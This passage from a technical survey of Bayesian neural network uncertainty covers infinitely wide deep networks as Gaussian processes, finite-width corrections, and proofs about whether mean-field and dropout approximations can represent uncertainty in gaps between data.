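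We cannot tell from the training data whether a prior is right about distant inputs. The marginal likelihood of a GP depends on the kernel only through its values between pairs of training inputs, so two kernels that agree on all of those pairs fit the data equally well, even if only one of them implies wide error bars outside the data.

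## Exact calculations for infinitely wide networks: depth

A network with several hidden layers also becomes a GP as its layers grow infinitely wide. Its kernel comes from applying the one-layer calculation repeatedly, so the formula for a GP's posterior variance still gives its uncertainty exactly. With ReLU units, extra layers eventually make the outputs at different inputs nearly identical, and training then removes a larger share of the prior variance in a gap in the data. In the limit of infinite depth, the uncertainty no longer depends on where the training data were.

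### From one layer's kernel to the next

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, derived the kernel layer by layer. Suppose that every bias has a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and every weight has one with variance $\sigma_w^2$ divided by the number of inputs to its layer. For inputs with $d$ dimensions, the total inputs to a unit in the first hidden layer have covariance

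$$K^0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x^\top x'}{d}.$$

The unit applies the activation function $\phi$ to its total input, and the next layer takes a weighted sum over many such units. By the central limit theorem this sum is again Gaussian, with covariance

$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big].$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances $K^{l-1}(x,x)$ and $K^{l-1}(x',x')$, and covariance $K^{l-1}(x,x')$. A network with $l$ hidden layers has kernel $K^l$. Lee and colleagues call the Gaussian process with this kernel a neural network Gaussian process (NNGP).

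In their main argument, the layers widen one after another, so that each layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs. In a real network, all the layers are finite at once. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proved the same limit for layers that widen together, even at different rates. The proof covers any fixed number of layers and any continuous activation function that grows no faster than a straight line, which includes ReLU and the usual S-shaped functions.

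For ReLU, the second term is the one-layer kernel from the previous section, with $K^{l-1}$ in place of $c$ and $\sigma_w^2$ in place of $A$. When $x'=x$, the recursion reduces to $K^l(x,x)=\sigma_b^2+\tfrac12\sigma_w^2K^{l-1}(x,x)$. A weight variance of 2 with no bias therefore keeps the variance constant from layer to layer, and the correlation between two inputs after $l$ layers is

$$\rho_l = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho_{l-1}^2}+(\pi-\arccos\rho_{l-1})\,\rho_{l-1}\Big).$$

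Two opposite inputs, $x$ and $-x$, start with a correlation of −1. Any unit that is active for one is off for the other, so the product of its two outputs is zero, and the correlation after one hidden layer is 0. After two, three and four layers it is 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60. It keeps rising towards 1 because the right-hand side of the formula exceeds $\rho_{l-1}$ whenever $\rho_{l-1}$ is below 1. The rise is slow, and expanding the formula near 1 shows that the difference $1-\rho_l$ eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/l^2$.

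### A gap between two observations

The example with noise-free observations at −1 and +1 shows what this does to the posterior. Take ReLU units, a weight variance of 2 and a bias variance of 1. (The one-layer figures differ from those for ReLU in the previous section, which used smaller weight variances and left out the output bias.)

Before the first activation, $K^0(x,x')=1+2xx'$. The variance is 3 at each observation and 1 at the midpoint. The covariance is −1 between the observations and 1 between the midpoint and either of them. One application of the ReLU formula gives

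$$K^1(1,1)=4,\quad K^1(0,0)=2,\quad K^1(-1,1)=1.508,\quad K^1(0,\pm1)=2.146.$$

Because of the symmetry, the posterior variance at the midpoint is

$$K^1(0,0)-\frac{2\,K^1(0,1)^2}{K^1(1,1)+K^1(-1,1)} = 2-\frac{2\times 2.146^2}{5.508} \approx 0.33.$$

Further layers repeat the same two steps. The table also gives the results at $x=3$, outside the data.

| Hidden layers | Prior variance at 0 | Posterior variance at 0 | Share left at 0 | Prior variance at 3 | Posterior variance at 3 | Share left at 3 |
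|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 16% | 20 | 3.09 | 15% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 13% | 21 | 3.94 | 19% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.43 | 11% | 22 | 4.32 | 20% |

All three networks have in-between uncertainty. The posterior variance in the gap rises slightly with depth, but only because each layer adds bias variance to the prior. As a fraction of the prior variance, it falls by about a third between one layer and three. With four and five layers, the posterior variance levels off at 0.44, while the prior variance keeps rising, to 5 and 6.

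The share at $x=3$ changes in the opposite direction. The sum of the two observations gives information about the function's level, and their difference gives information about its slope. From one layer to three, the variance reduction at $x=3$ due to the sum grows from 8.2 to 14.0, but the reduction due to the difference falls from 8.7 to 3.6. Deeper networks learn more from these data about the level and less about the slope, and the slope matters more outside the data than at the midpoint.

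This rise at $x=3$ can't continue indefinitely. A single noise-free observation leaves a share $1-\rho^2$ of the prior variance at a new input, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the observed output and the output at the new input. Further observations can only reduce that share. As all correlations approach 1, the remaining share must therefore approach zero everywhere, inside the gap and outside.

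### Order and chaos in very deep networks

With other activation functions, depth can also drive correlations down. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, studied how signals pass through wide networks with random weights. For a bounded activation function such as tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, the variance of a unit's total input settles at a fixed value $q^*$ after some layers. What happens to the correlation between two inputs then depends on

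$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big],$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. This number is the factor by which one layer multiplies a small difference between the correlation and 1.

If $\chi_1$ is below 1, the network is in an ordered phase, and any two inputs end up perfectly correlated because the biases, which are the same for every input, dominate. If $\chi_1$ is above 1, the network is in a chaotic phase, and large weights pull even similar inputs apart until every pair has the same correlation $c^*$, which is less than 1. In both phases the correlation approaches its final value exponentially. In the ordered phase the difference shrinks like $e^{-l/\xi}$, where the depth scale $\xi=-1/\log\chi_1$ becomes infinite at the boundary between the phases.

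ReLU networks have no chaotic phase of this kind. Lee and colleagues note that their inputs become perfectly correlated for every choice of $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, though the variance can stay finite or grow without limit. Since the slope of a ReLU is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, $\chi_1=\sigma_w^2/2$. A weight variance of 2 therefore lies on the boundary, $\chi_1=1$, which is why the correlations in the example above rise slowly. With a weight variance of 1, each layer roughly halves the remaining difference, so ten layers reduce it about a thousandfold.

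These limits have direct consequences for gaps. In the limit of the ordered phase, the kernel equals $q^*$ for every pair of inputs, so every function under the prior is a constant. With $N$ observations and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior variance is

$$\frac{q^*\sigma^2}{Nq^*+\sigma^2}$$

at every input. If $q^*=2$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, then 100 observations leave a variance of 0.001 at the data, in any gap and at any distance outside. The network is certain everywhere, as the model with only two candidate functions was.

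In the chaotic limit, the network is equally uncertain at every input outside the training set. If $c^*=0.5$, two noise-free observations leave two-thirds of the prior variance at all other inputs, even those right beside an observation. Adding layers in this phase raises the uncertainty in a gap between observations, but eventually an observation reduces uncertainty no more at nearby inputs than at distant ones. A detector based on that uncertainty would flag ordinary test inputs as often as unfamiliar ones.

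Near the boundary, a deep kernel can stay useful for many layers. Lee and colleagues tested NNGPs on small images and found that accuracy was highest near the boundary and fell away from it, more quickly in deeper networks. They explain that the data can inform a prediction only through the difference between $K^l$ and its limit, which becomes too small for the computer to represent as layers are added. Their best tanh kernel for 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, had 50 layers. The weight and bias variances therefore determine how many layers a network can have before its uncertainty stops reflecting the data.

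### Why the prior variance needs scaling

All these results assume weight variances divided by the width of the preceding layer. Without that division, the prior variance grows with every layer by a factor proportional to the width. Consider the network with four hidden layers of 50 ReLU units in which every weight and bias has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1. At the origin, the total input to a first-layer unit is just its bias, with variance 1. Each of the 50 units in a layer then passes on half its variance on average, so the variance $q$ becomes $1+25q$ at the next layer:

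$$1 \;\to\; 26 \;\to\; 651 \;\to\; 16{,}276 \;\to\; 406{,}901.$$

The output's standard deviation is the square root of the last number, about 640, which agrees with the order of magnitude of 1,000 that Foong and colleagues give. This calculation is exact for the finite network, not just in the infinite-width limit. With 500 units per layer, the standard deviation would be about 63,000. Setting the weight variance to 2 divided by the width replaces the factor of 25 with 1, so the output variance is 5 for any width.

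The prior variance still depends on depth after scaling by width. If $\sigma_w^2$ is 4, the variance at the origin roughly doubles at each layer and reaches 2,047 after ten hidden layers, compared with 11 for $\sigma_w^2=2$ and about 2 for $\sigma_w^2=1$. The choice of $\sigma_w^2$ also affects the posterior. When the data have no noise, multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies the posterior variance by the same constant but leaves the mean prediction unchanged. A badly scaled prior can therefore produce huge error bars in a gap between data points without visibly changing the fit.

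### How well the limit describes finite networks

In a finite network, the kernel is random. Given the outputs of the last hidden layer, the network's output is exactly Gaussian, but its variance depends on the weights in the earlier layers. The prior is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for ReLU networks without biases. If $\sigma_w^2=2$ and each hidden layer has $n$ units, every layer multiplies the variance by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/n$. After $L$ hidden layers, the kurtosis of the output, a measure of how heavy its tails are, is

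$$3\Big(1+\frac{5}{n}\Big)^{L},$$

compared with 3 for a Gaussian. One layer of 50 units gives 3.3, three layers of 50 give 4.0, and three layers of 1,000 give 3.05. The departure from a Gaussian is thus roughly proportional to depth divided by width.

Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, obtained bounds of the same order, $L/n$, on the distance between a ReLU network's output at a single input and its Gaussian limit, for suitable weight and bias variances. For general activation functions and weights that need not be Gaussian, the bounds are looser, of order $1/\sqrt n$ at fixed depth. These looser bounds guarantee convergence for a growing depth only if it increases no faster than $(\log_2 n)^{1/3}$, so widening the layers from a thousand units to a million allows only about 26% more layers. Celli notes that this restriction is not sharp in several cases. *Lifting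 Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) describes the theory of convergence rates as less developed than the qualitative theory.

For uncertainty away from the data, the posterior matters more than the prior. The posterior also converges to that of the GP as the layers widen, and *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (2025) quantifies this convergence. Matthews and colleagues compared the GP with a network of practical size, which had three hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, using HMC combined with a second sampler for the network. The two agreed closely on five of six small datasets. On one of these, with 100 observations of a single input variable, the sampling took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the GP took seconds.

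The exception was a dataset on the resistance of yacht hulls, which had six input variables, the most of any they tried. On this dataset, the finite network assigned clearly higher probability to the test data. Matthews and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to larger problems, where they could not run the sampler. Foong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on gaps. They sampled the posterior of a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, trained on two separate clusters, and found it almost indistinguishable from the GP's. Both had much more variance between the clusters than at them.

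Work on large deviations, the theory of very improbable events, describes where the Gaussian limit fails. Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* that, for networks without biases, the probability of an output near $\sqrt n\,y$ falls roughly as $e^{-nI(y)}$, where $I$ is the rate function. Their result covers ReLU and applies to the whole output function on a bounded set of inputs. For a Gaussian, $I$ is proportional to $y^2$.

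Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, computed rate functions for ReLU and tanh networks with one hidden layer. The ReLU rate function matches the Gaussian one near zero but differs from it further out, so the GP describes typical outputs well and extreme ones badly. In simulations with 32 to 256 hidden units, the observed tail probabilities moved closer to the predicted rates as the width grew. The tanh rate function was smoother. Because tanh outputs never exceed 1 in size, the variance of the mixture can't exceed $\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2$, while ReLU has no such cap. For deeper networks, they solved a simpler case with linear activations and a single input, where the rate function $I$ grows only as $|y|^{2/(L+1)}$ for large $y$. Doubling an extreme output would quadruple $I$ for a Gaussian, but here it doubles $I$ with one hidden layer and raises it by only 41% with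 three.

These extreme outputs are about $\sqrt n$ times larger than typical ones, so they have little effect on error bars of two standard deviations. Papagiannouli and colleagues also find a difference from the NNGP that could matter more. An NNGP's kernel is fixed, but in their theory the posterior kernel depends on the observed outcomes, and the posterior's predictions differ systematically from the GP's as the test input moves away from the training data. This holds when the weight of the data in the posterior increases in proportion to the width. Under an ordinary likelihood that weight stays fixed, and the posterior of a wide network still approaches the GP's.

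## Proofs about approximate uncertainty between data regions

A wide one-layer ReLU network can lose its in-between uncertainty when MFVI or Monte Carlo dropout replaces exact inference. Foong and colleagues proved that, with one hidden layer, neither method can give low variance at certain pairs of points and much higher variance between them. They also proved that a second hidden layer removes this limit, but this does not guarantee that training finds the right uncertainty. A theorem about very wide networks describes a case in which the best mean-field approximation ignores the data.

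### The limits for one hidden layer

Write the network as

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i\,\psi(a_i(x)), \qquad a_i(x) = u_i^\top x + c_i, \qquad \psi(a)=\max(0,a).$$

Here $u_i$ contains the incoming weights of hidden unit $i$, $c_i$ is its bias, and $w_i$ is its output weight. Let $V(x)$ be the variance of $f(x)$ under the approximate posterior.

The mean-field theorem assumes that all the weights and biases are independent Gaussians. For certain points $r$ on the line segment between $p$ and $q$, it gives

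$$V(r) \le V(p)+V(q).$$

The bound holds if the segment passes through the origin and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$. It also holds if the segment is parallel to a coordinate axis and crosses the plane where that coordinate is zero, and $r is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$. For a network with a single input, both conditions mean that $p$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of zero and $r$ is nearer to zero than either.

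The dropout theorem assumes that dropout removes hidden units but never inputs. The variance $V$ is then a convex function of $x$, so at any point on the line segment between $p$ and $q$ it cannot exceed the larger of $V(p)$ and $V(q)$.

Suppose that an approximation has a variance of 0.01 at each of the observations at −1 and +1. At the midpoint, a mean-field network can then have a variance of at most 0.02, and a dropout network at most 0.01. The exact variance there is about 0.33 for the one-layer network calculated in the previous section. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.14 for the mean-field limit and 0.57 for the exact value. To reach a variance of 0.33 at the midpoint, a mean-field network would need variances at the two observations that add up to at least 0.33, or a standard deviation of about 0.41 at each if the two were equal. Noise-free observations, however, leave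 no uncertainty at those points.

Both limits hold for any number of hidden units. They depend only on the approximating family, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot remove them. The mean-field limit also applies to other methods that use independent Gaussians, such as a Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix and samples the weights.

### Why the dropout variance is convex

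The proof starts from the law of total variance. Let $\theta_{\mathrm{in}}$ stand for all the incoming weights and hidden biases. Then

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid\theta_{\mathrm{in}})\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\theta_{\mathrm{in}}]\big).$$

If dropout never removes inputs, $\theta_{\mathrm{in}}$ is fixed, so the second term is zero. All the variance then comes from the output weights, because removing hidden unit $i$ has the same effect as setting $w_i$ to zero.

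Dropout removes each unit independently, so the variances of the units' contributions add up:

$$V(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b).$$

For a dropout rate $\delta$ and a trained weight $\hat w_i$, the variance of $w_i$ is $\delta(1-\delta)\hat w_i^2$.

The squared ReLU is zero for negative $a$ and $a^2$ for positive $a$, so it is convex. It remains convex as a function of $x$ because $a_i(x)$ changes linearly along any line. A sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is also convex, which completes the proof.

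Independence matters in the step where the variances add up. If the output weights were correlated, $V(x)$ would also contain the terms $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,w_j)\,\psi(a_i(x))\,\psi(a_j(x))$ for each pair of units, and these can be negative. Three hidden units are enough to show the effect. The function

$$t(x) = \psi(x+1) - 2\psi(x) + \psi(x-1)$$

is a triangle with height 1 at $x=0$ that falls to zero at −1 and +1. Let the output weights be $z$, $-2z$ and $z$, where $z$ is random with mean zero and variance 1, so that every sampled function is a multiple of the triangle. Compare this with independent output weights that have the same variances of 1, 4 and 1.

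| Input | Variance with correlated weights | Variance with independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 0 | 8 |

With correlated weights, the contributions of the three units cancel at +1. Independent contributions can't cancel, so the variance keeps growing as more units switch on.

The proof uses the ReLU only in the convexity step. Foong and colleagues note that it also works for any other activation function whose square is convex. A radial-basis unit does not meet this condition. If its centre is at 0 and its width $\sigma_g$ is 0.4, its squared output is 1 at the centre and 0.002 at −1 and +1. Randomly dropping this unit would produce variance in the gap and almost none at the observations, even though the weights are independent.

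### Why mean-field Gaussians have a similar limit

In a mean-field network the incoming weights are random too. For each setting of $\theta_{\mathrm{in}}$, the variance due to the output weights is convex by the argument above, and an average of convex functions is convex. The other term in the law of total variance no longer vanishes. Because the parameters of different units are independent, it equals

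$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\theta_{\mathrm{in}}]\big) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i]^2\;\mathrm{Var}\big(\psi(a_i(x))\big).$$

This sum need not be convex, but its shape is still restricted. Take a network with one input. The total input to a unit, $a(x)=ux+c$, is Gaussian with

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}[u]\,x+\mathbb{E}[c], \qquad s^2(x) = \mathrm{Var}(u)\,x^2+\mathrm{Var}(c).$$

The variance $s^2$ is the same at $x$ and $-x$ because $u$ and $c$ are independent. If they were correlated, it would contain the extra term $2x\,\mathrm{Cov}(u,c)$.

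The variance of the unit's output is $s^2$ multiplied by an increasing function of $m/s$. If $\mathbb{E}[u]$ is positive, $m$ is larger at a positive input than at its mirror image, and so is the output variance. Foong and colleagues show that this variance also increases as the input increases from zero. Suppose that $p$ is negative, $q$ is positive and $r$ is nearer to zero than both. A unit with positive $\mathbb{E}[u]$ then contributes no more variance at $r$ than at $q$, and by symmetry a unit with negative $\mathbb{E}[u]$ contributes no more at $r$ than at $p$. The convex term at $r$ is at most the larger of its values at $p$ and $q$. Adding these bounds shows that $V(r)$ is at most $V(p)+V(q)$.

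The theorem would be false without the condition about the origin. A counterexample is a single unit with an output weight of 1 and a bias of 7, both with almost no variance, and an incoming weight with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.1.

| Input | Mean of total input | Standard deviation of total input | Variance of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | −2 | 0.9 | 0.002 |

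At $x=5$ the unit is on and the uncertain slope has a large effect, while at $x=9$ the unit is nearly always off. The variance in the gap is therefore about 20 times the sum of the variances at 1 and 9, although all the parameters are independent Gaussians. If we subtract 5 from every input before training, the gap runs from −4 to 4, with the origin in the middle, and the bound applies. Practitioners usually centre their inputs, so the theorem covers a gap in the middle of the data, but not necessarily gaps elsewhere. Foong and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem bounds the variance only along certain lines, though they observed similar behaviour along other lines in experiments.

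The same bound holds for a linearised Laplace approximation with a diagonal covariance and one input. A ReLU unit then adds to the variance only where it is active. A unit active at $r$ is also active at $p$ or $q$, and its contribution at one of them is at least as large as at $r$. Linearised predictions can therefore show in-between uncertainty around the origin only if the approximation keeps covariances between weights.

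### What a second hidden layer changes

Foong and colleagues' third theorem concerns ReLU networks with two hidden layers. The target mean $g$ can be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and the target variance $h$ can be any continuous, non-negative function on the same set. For any tolerance, some sufficiently wide network with independent Gaussian weights has a mean within that tolerance of $g$ and a variance within that tolerance of $h$ at every input in the set. The same is true for dropout at any rate strictly between 0 and 1, if dropout never removes inputs.

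The mean-field construction uses two units in the second hidden layer. The parameters below them have such small variances that the total input to each unit is almost a fixed function of $x$. By the universal approximation theorem, a wide enough first layer can make these functions as close as desired to any continuous functions. One unit carries the mean and receives $g(x)-\min g$, which is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The other carries the standard deviation and receives $\sqrt{h(x)}$. The mean unit has an output weight close to 1, and the output bias is close to $\min g$. The standard deviation unit has a random output weight $z$ with mean 0 and variance 1. The output is then approximately

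$$f(x) \approx g(x) + z\sqrt{h(x)},$$

which has mean $g(x)$ and variance $h(x)$.

Three first-layer units with almost fixed weights can produce the triangle $t(x)$ as the input to one second-layer unit. If the output weight $z$ of that unit has mean 0 and variance 0.33, the network has a variance of 0.33 at the midpoint of the gap and almost none at −1 and +1. Because $z$ multiplies the whole triangle, the three first-layer units affect the output as if their output weights were $z$, $-2z$ and $z$. These effective weights are correlated, as in the table above, even though the network's actual weights are all independent. The proof of convexity fails here because the input to the second-layer unit is not a linear function of $x$.

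Dropout needs a different construction because it makes every unit's contribution noisy. The variance comes from two identical second-layer units with output weights of +1 and −1. Their contributions cancel on average, but dropout sometimes removes only one of them, which gives a variance of $2\delta(1-\delta)$ times the square of their output. The mean comes from averaging many copies of a unit, which cancels most of the dropout noise.

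The theorem covers the mean and variance at each input separately, but not how outputs at different inputs vary together. In the mean-field construction, the same number $z$ sets the deviation from the mean everywhere. If the data have two gaps, a sampled function that is above the mean in one gap is also above it in the other. One measurement in either gap would then determine $z$ and remove the uncertainty in both, which is implausible if the gaps are far apart.

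If dropout also removes inputs, the theorem fails at any depth. Take a network with one input. With probability $\delta$, dropout removes that input and the network gives the same output everywhere. Suppose that the output has a standard deviation below $\epsilon$ at both $x$ and $x'$. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable can be many standard deviations from its mean, some of the draws with equal outputs must lie close to both means. It follows that

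$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}[f(x')]\big| \le 2\epsilon\sqrt{2/\delta}.$$

With a dropout rate of 0.05, the right-hand side is about $12.6\,\epsilon$. So if a network's mean predictions at two inputs are −1 and +1, its standard deviation must be at least 0.16 at one of them, no matter how much data it has there. The restriction is much weaker for points that differ in many coordinates, because dropout rarely removes all of those coordinates at once.

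### Depth in place of correlated weights

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue more generally that a deep network does not need correlated weights. This matters in practice because modelling correlations takes much more computation. For a layer with $K$ inputs and $K$ outputs, they give the time for one pass as order $K^2$ under MFVI and $K^{12}$ under variational inference with a full covariance matrix.

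Their argument begins with linear networks, which have no activation function. Such a network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so it is equivalent to a single matrix, the product matrix $M$. The entries of $M$ can be correlated even if all the individual weights are independent. With two weight matrices, $M=W^{(2)}W^{(1)}$, each entry is

$$m_{ab} = \sum_i w^{(2)}_{ai}\,w^{(1)}_{ib}.$$

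Two entries in the same row share the weights $w^{(2)}_{ai}$, and two entries in the same column share the weights $w^{(1)}_{ib}$, so either pair can be correlated. Entries in different rows and columns share no weights, so they are uncorrelated. With a third weight matrix, even these entries share weights, because paths from any input to any output can pass through the same middle weight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with three or more weight matrices, all pairs of entries can have non-zero covariance at once.

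This does not mean that every pattern of covariance is possible. Three 50-by-50 matrices of independent Gaussian weights have 15,000 adjustable means and variances, while a full Gaussian distribution over one such matrix has about 3.1 million adjustable numbers. Three layers can, however, reproduce a matrix-variate Gaussian, which is a common compromise between independent weights and a full covariance matrix. Let $M=ABC$, where $A$ and $C$ are fixed and the entries of $B$ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Then

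$$\mathrm{Cov}(m_{ab},m_{cd}) = (AA^\top)_{ac}\,(C^\top C)_{bd}.$$

The covariance between two entries is the product of a number that depends only on their rows and a number that depends only on their columns, which is the defining property of a matrix-variate Gaussian. Suitable choices of $A$, $C$ and the means of $B$ give any matrix-variate Gaussian.

Farquhar and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear networks by noting that a network with a piecewise-linear activation function is linear in a small region around almost any input. Within that region, each activation only multiplies its input by a constant, so the network again has a product matrix. They prove that all entries of this matrix can be correlated if there are at least three weight matrices and the activation never has a slope of zero. The slope condition excludes ReLU because a whole layer of ReLU units might be off at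 some input, though they found this to be very rare in a trained network.

Correlations in the product matrix $M$ are not sufficient for in-between uncertainty. The output of a linear network is $Mx$, and the variance of each output is a convex quadratic function of $x$ whatever the covariance of $M$. A deep linear network therefore cannot be more uncertain in a gap than at both ends. The local version of the result is similarly limited because it describes the network around one input, while uncertainty in a gap depends on how the function changes between distant inputs.

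A further proposition applies directly to nonlinear predictions. It states that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate the density of any predictive distribution, not just its mean and variance, under mild conditions on the density and the activation function. The first hidden layer passes on an almost exact copy of the input together with a Gaussian random number $Z$, which comes from the bias of one extra unit. The rest of the network approximates the function

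$$(x,Z)\;\mapsto\;F_{x}^{-1}\big(\Phi(Z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and $F_x$ that of the desired prediction at $x$. The function $\Phi$ turns $Z$ into a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and $F_x^{-1}$ turns that into a draw from the desired distribution. The network can thus represent a prediction with two separate peaks, for example, which a mean and variance cannot describe. As in Foong and colleagues' construction, though, one random number controls the output at every input. A function that is at the upper edge of the error bars in one gap is at the upper edge everywhere.

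Farquhar and colleagues give several caveats. The second hidden layer may have to be extremely wide, and most weights must have very small variances, so the solution may have a poor ELBO. It may be difficult to find a prior on the weights that implies the desired prior on functions. Finally, the approximation with the best ELBO for weights need not be the one with the best equivalent objective for functions.

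Small weight variances lower the ELBO by increasing its KL penalty. If a weight's standard deviation is a hundredth of its prior value, the penalty for that weight is about 4.1, even if its mean equals the prior mean. For all 2,701 weights and biases in a network with one input and two hidden layers of 50 units, the total would be about 11,000. The likelihood part of the ELBO does not directly favour the correct variance in a gap, because it depends only on the outputs at the training inputs.

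### Where the two groups agree and differ

Farquhar and colleagues accept all of Foong and colleagues' proofs. Both groups agree that mean-field networks with one hidden layer can have a serious problem and that good mean-field approximations exist for networks with two hidden layers. Neither group proves that variational inference finds these approximations. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, repeats this concession. The groups disagree about how relevant the one-layer limitation is to the large, deep networks that people use.

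Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to a network's numerical outputs, not a classifier's decisions, and that it depends on the position and orientation of the data relative to the axes. They also argue that it becomes very weak with many input dimensions. Applying the bound repeatedly limits the variance inside a box around the origin to the sum of the variances at its corners. A box in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners, so the bound allows the variance inside to be up to 1,024 times the average at the corners.

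This objection is weaker for a gap between two clusters. If the data consist only of two clusters of equal size, centring the inputs puts the origin halfway between them. The bound then limits the variance at the midpoint to the sum of the variances at the two cluster centres, in any number of dimensions. The objection is stronger when many clusters surround a gap, but even then a loose upper bound only allows high variance and doesn't show that a trained network has it.

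The groups also judge approximations differently. Foong and colleagues compare the predictions with those of exact inference for the same network and prior, mostly on small regression problems. Farquhar and colleagues look mainly at the performance of classifiers and the distribution of the weights, often in much larger networks. For uncertainty in gaps, comparing predictions is more informative, since a classifier can do well on test images that resemble its training images whatever its uncertainty elsewhere. The evidence from large networks is still relevant to whether correlated weights justify the extra computation in ordinary use, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that it may be better to use that computation for a larger network.

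### Very wide networks that return to the prior

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, studied the mean-field approximation with the highest ELBO rather than which approximations exist. Their theorem applies to networks of any depth with an odd activation function ($\phi(-a)=-\phi(a)$), such as tanh. It assumes that the activation's slope is bounded, the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, and the network has no output bias, though they have a similar result for networks with one. As the hidden layers widen and the dataset stays fixed, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior. The exact posterior, which approaches that of a GP, does fit the data.

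The reason is clearest for a network with one input and one hidden layer of $M$ units. With standard Gaussian priors on the weights and a factor of $1/\sqrt M$ in front of the sum, the mean prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}[w_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(a_i(x))\big].$$

A unit contributes only if both factors are non-zero. If its incoming weight and bias have mean zero, $a_i(x)$ is symmetric around zero and the average of an odd function of it is zero. Both the incoming and the outgoing parameters must therefore move away from their prior means, and the KL term in the ELBO penalises each by half the square of its mean. For an activation function whose slope never exceeds 1, this gives

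$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{1+x^2}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The KL divergence of the best approximation cannot grow with the width to compensate. The prior is itself a mean-field distribution and has a KL divergence of zero, so the best approximation must improve on the prior's expected log-likelihood by at least its own KL divergence. This improvement has an upper limit that does not depend on the width, which therefore also bounds the KL divergence. As the width grows, the mean prediction shrinks to zero, and Coker and colleagues show by a similar but longer argument that the variance returns to its prior value. The improvement in fit then vanishes, so the KL divergence also goes to zero.

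For example, suppose a tanh network has observations of −1 at $x=-1$ and +1 at $x=+1$, with a noise variance of 0.1. The KL divergence of the best approximation is at most 20, and the mean prediction at either observation is at most $28/\sqrt M$ in size. This bound is 0.28 with $M=10{,}000$ hidden units, far too small to fit outcomes of size 1, and 0.03 with a million. In Coker and colleagues' experiment with two observations, the mean was already within about 0.01 of zero at widths above roughly 1,000.

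A very wide network of this kind is too uncertain at the data, which is a different failure from overconfidence in a gap. Its variance no longer depends on where the data are. For a tanh network with one hidden layer, the prior variance is lowest at the origin, so a gap in the middle of centred data would have lower variance than the data on either side.

The theorem is compatible with the existence results, because a wide tanh network does have mean-field approximations that predict well. These have a lower ELBO than an approximation close to the prior, as Farquhar and colleagues warned might happen. With $N$ observations and $L$ hidden layers, the proof requires the width to be much larger than $N^{L+1}$, which is a million units per layer for 100 observations and two hidden layers. Coker and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too loose for networks of the usual size.

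ReLU networks escape the theorem because the average output of a ReLU unit is positive even under the prior. With one input and one hidden layer, it is $\sqrt{(1+x^2)/2\pi}$. Raising the mean of every output weight from 0 to $1/\sqrt M$ costs a total KL penalty of only 0.5, however many units there are, because the $M$ small penalties add up to a fixed amount. The $M$ small changes in the output also add up, and the mean prediction becomes

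$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \sqrt{\frac{1+x^2}{2\pi}},$$

which is 0.40 at the origin and 0.56 at −1 and +1. Coker and colleagues construct a dataset with outcomes close to such a curve and prove that the best mean-field approximation does not return to the prior mean on it. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, an earlier version from 2021, had reported experiments in which ReLU networks seemed to behave like those with odd activations, but the constructed dataset shows that this is not true in general.

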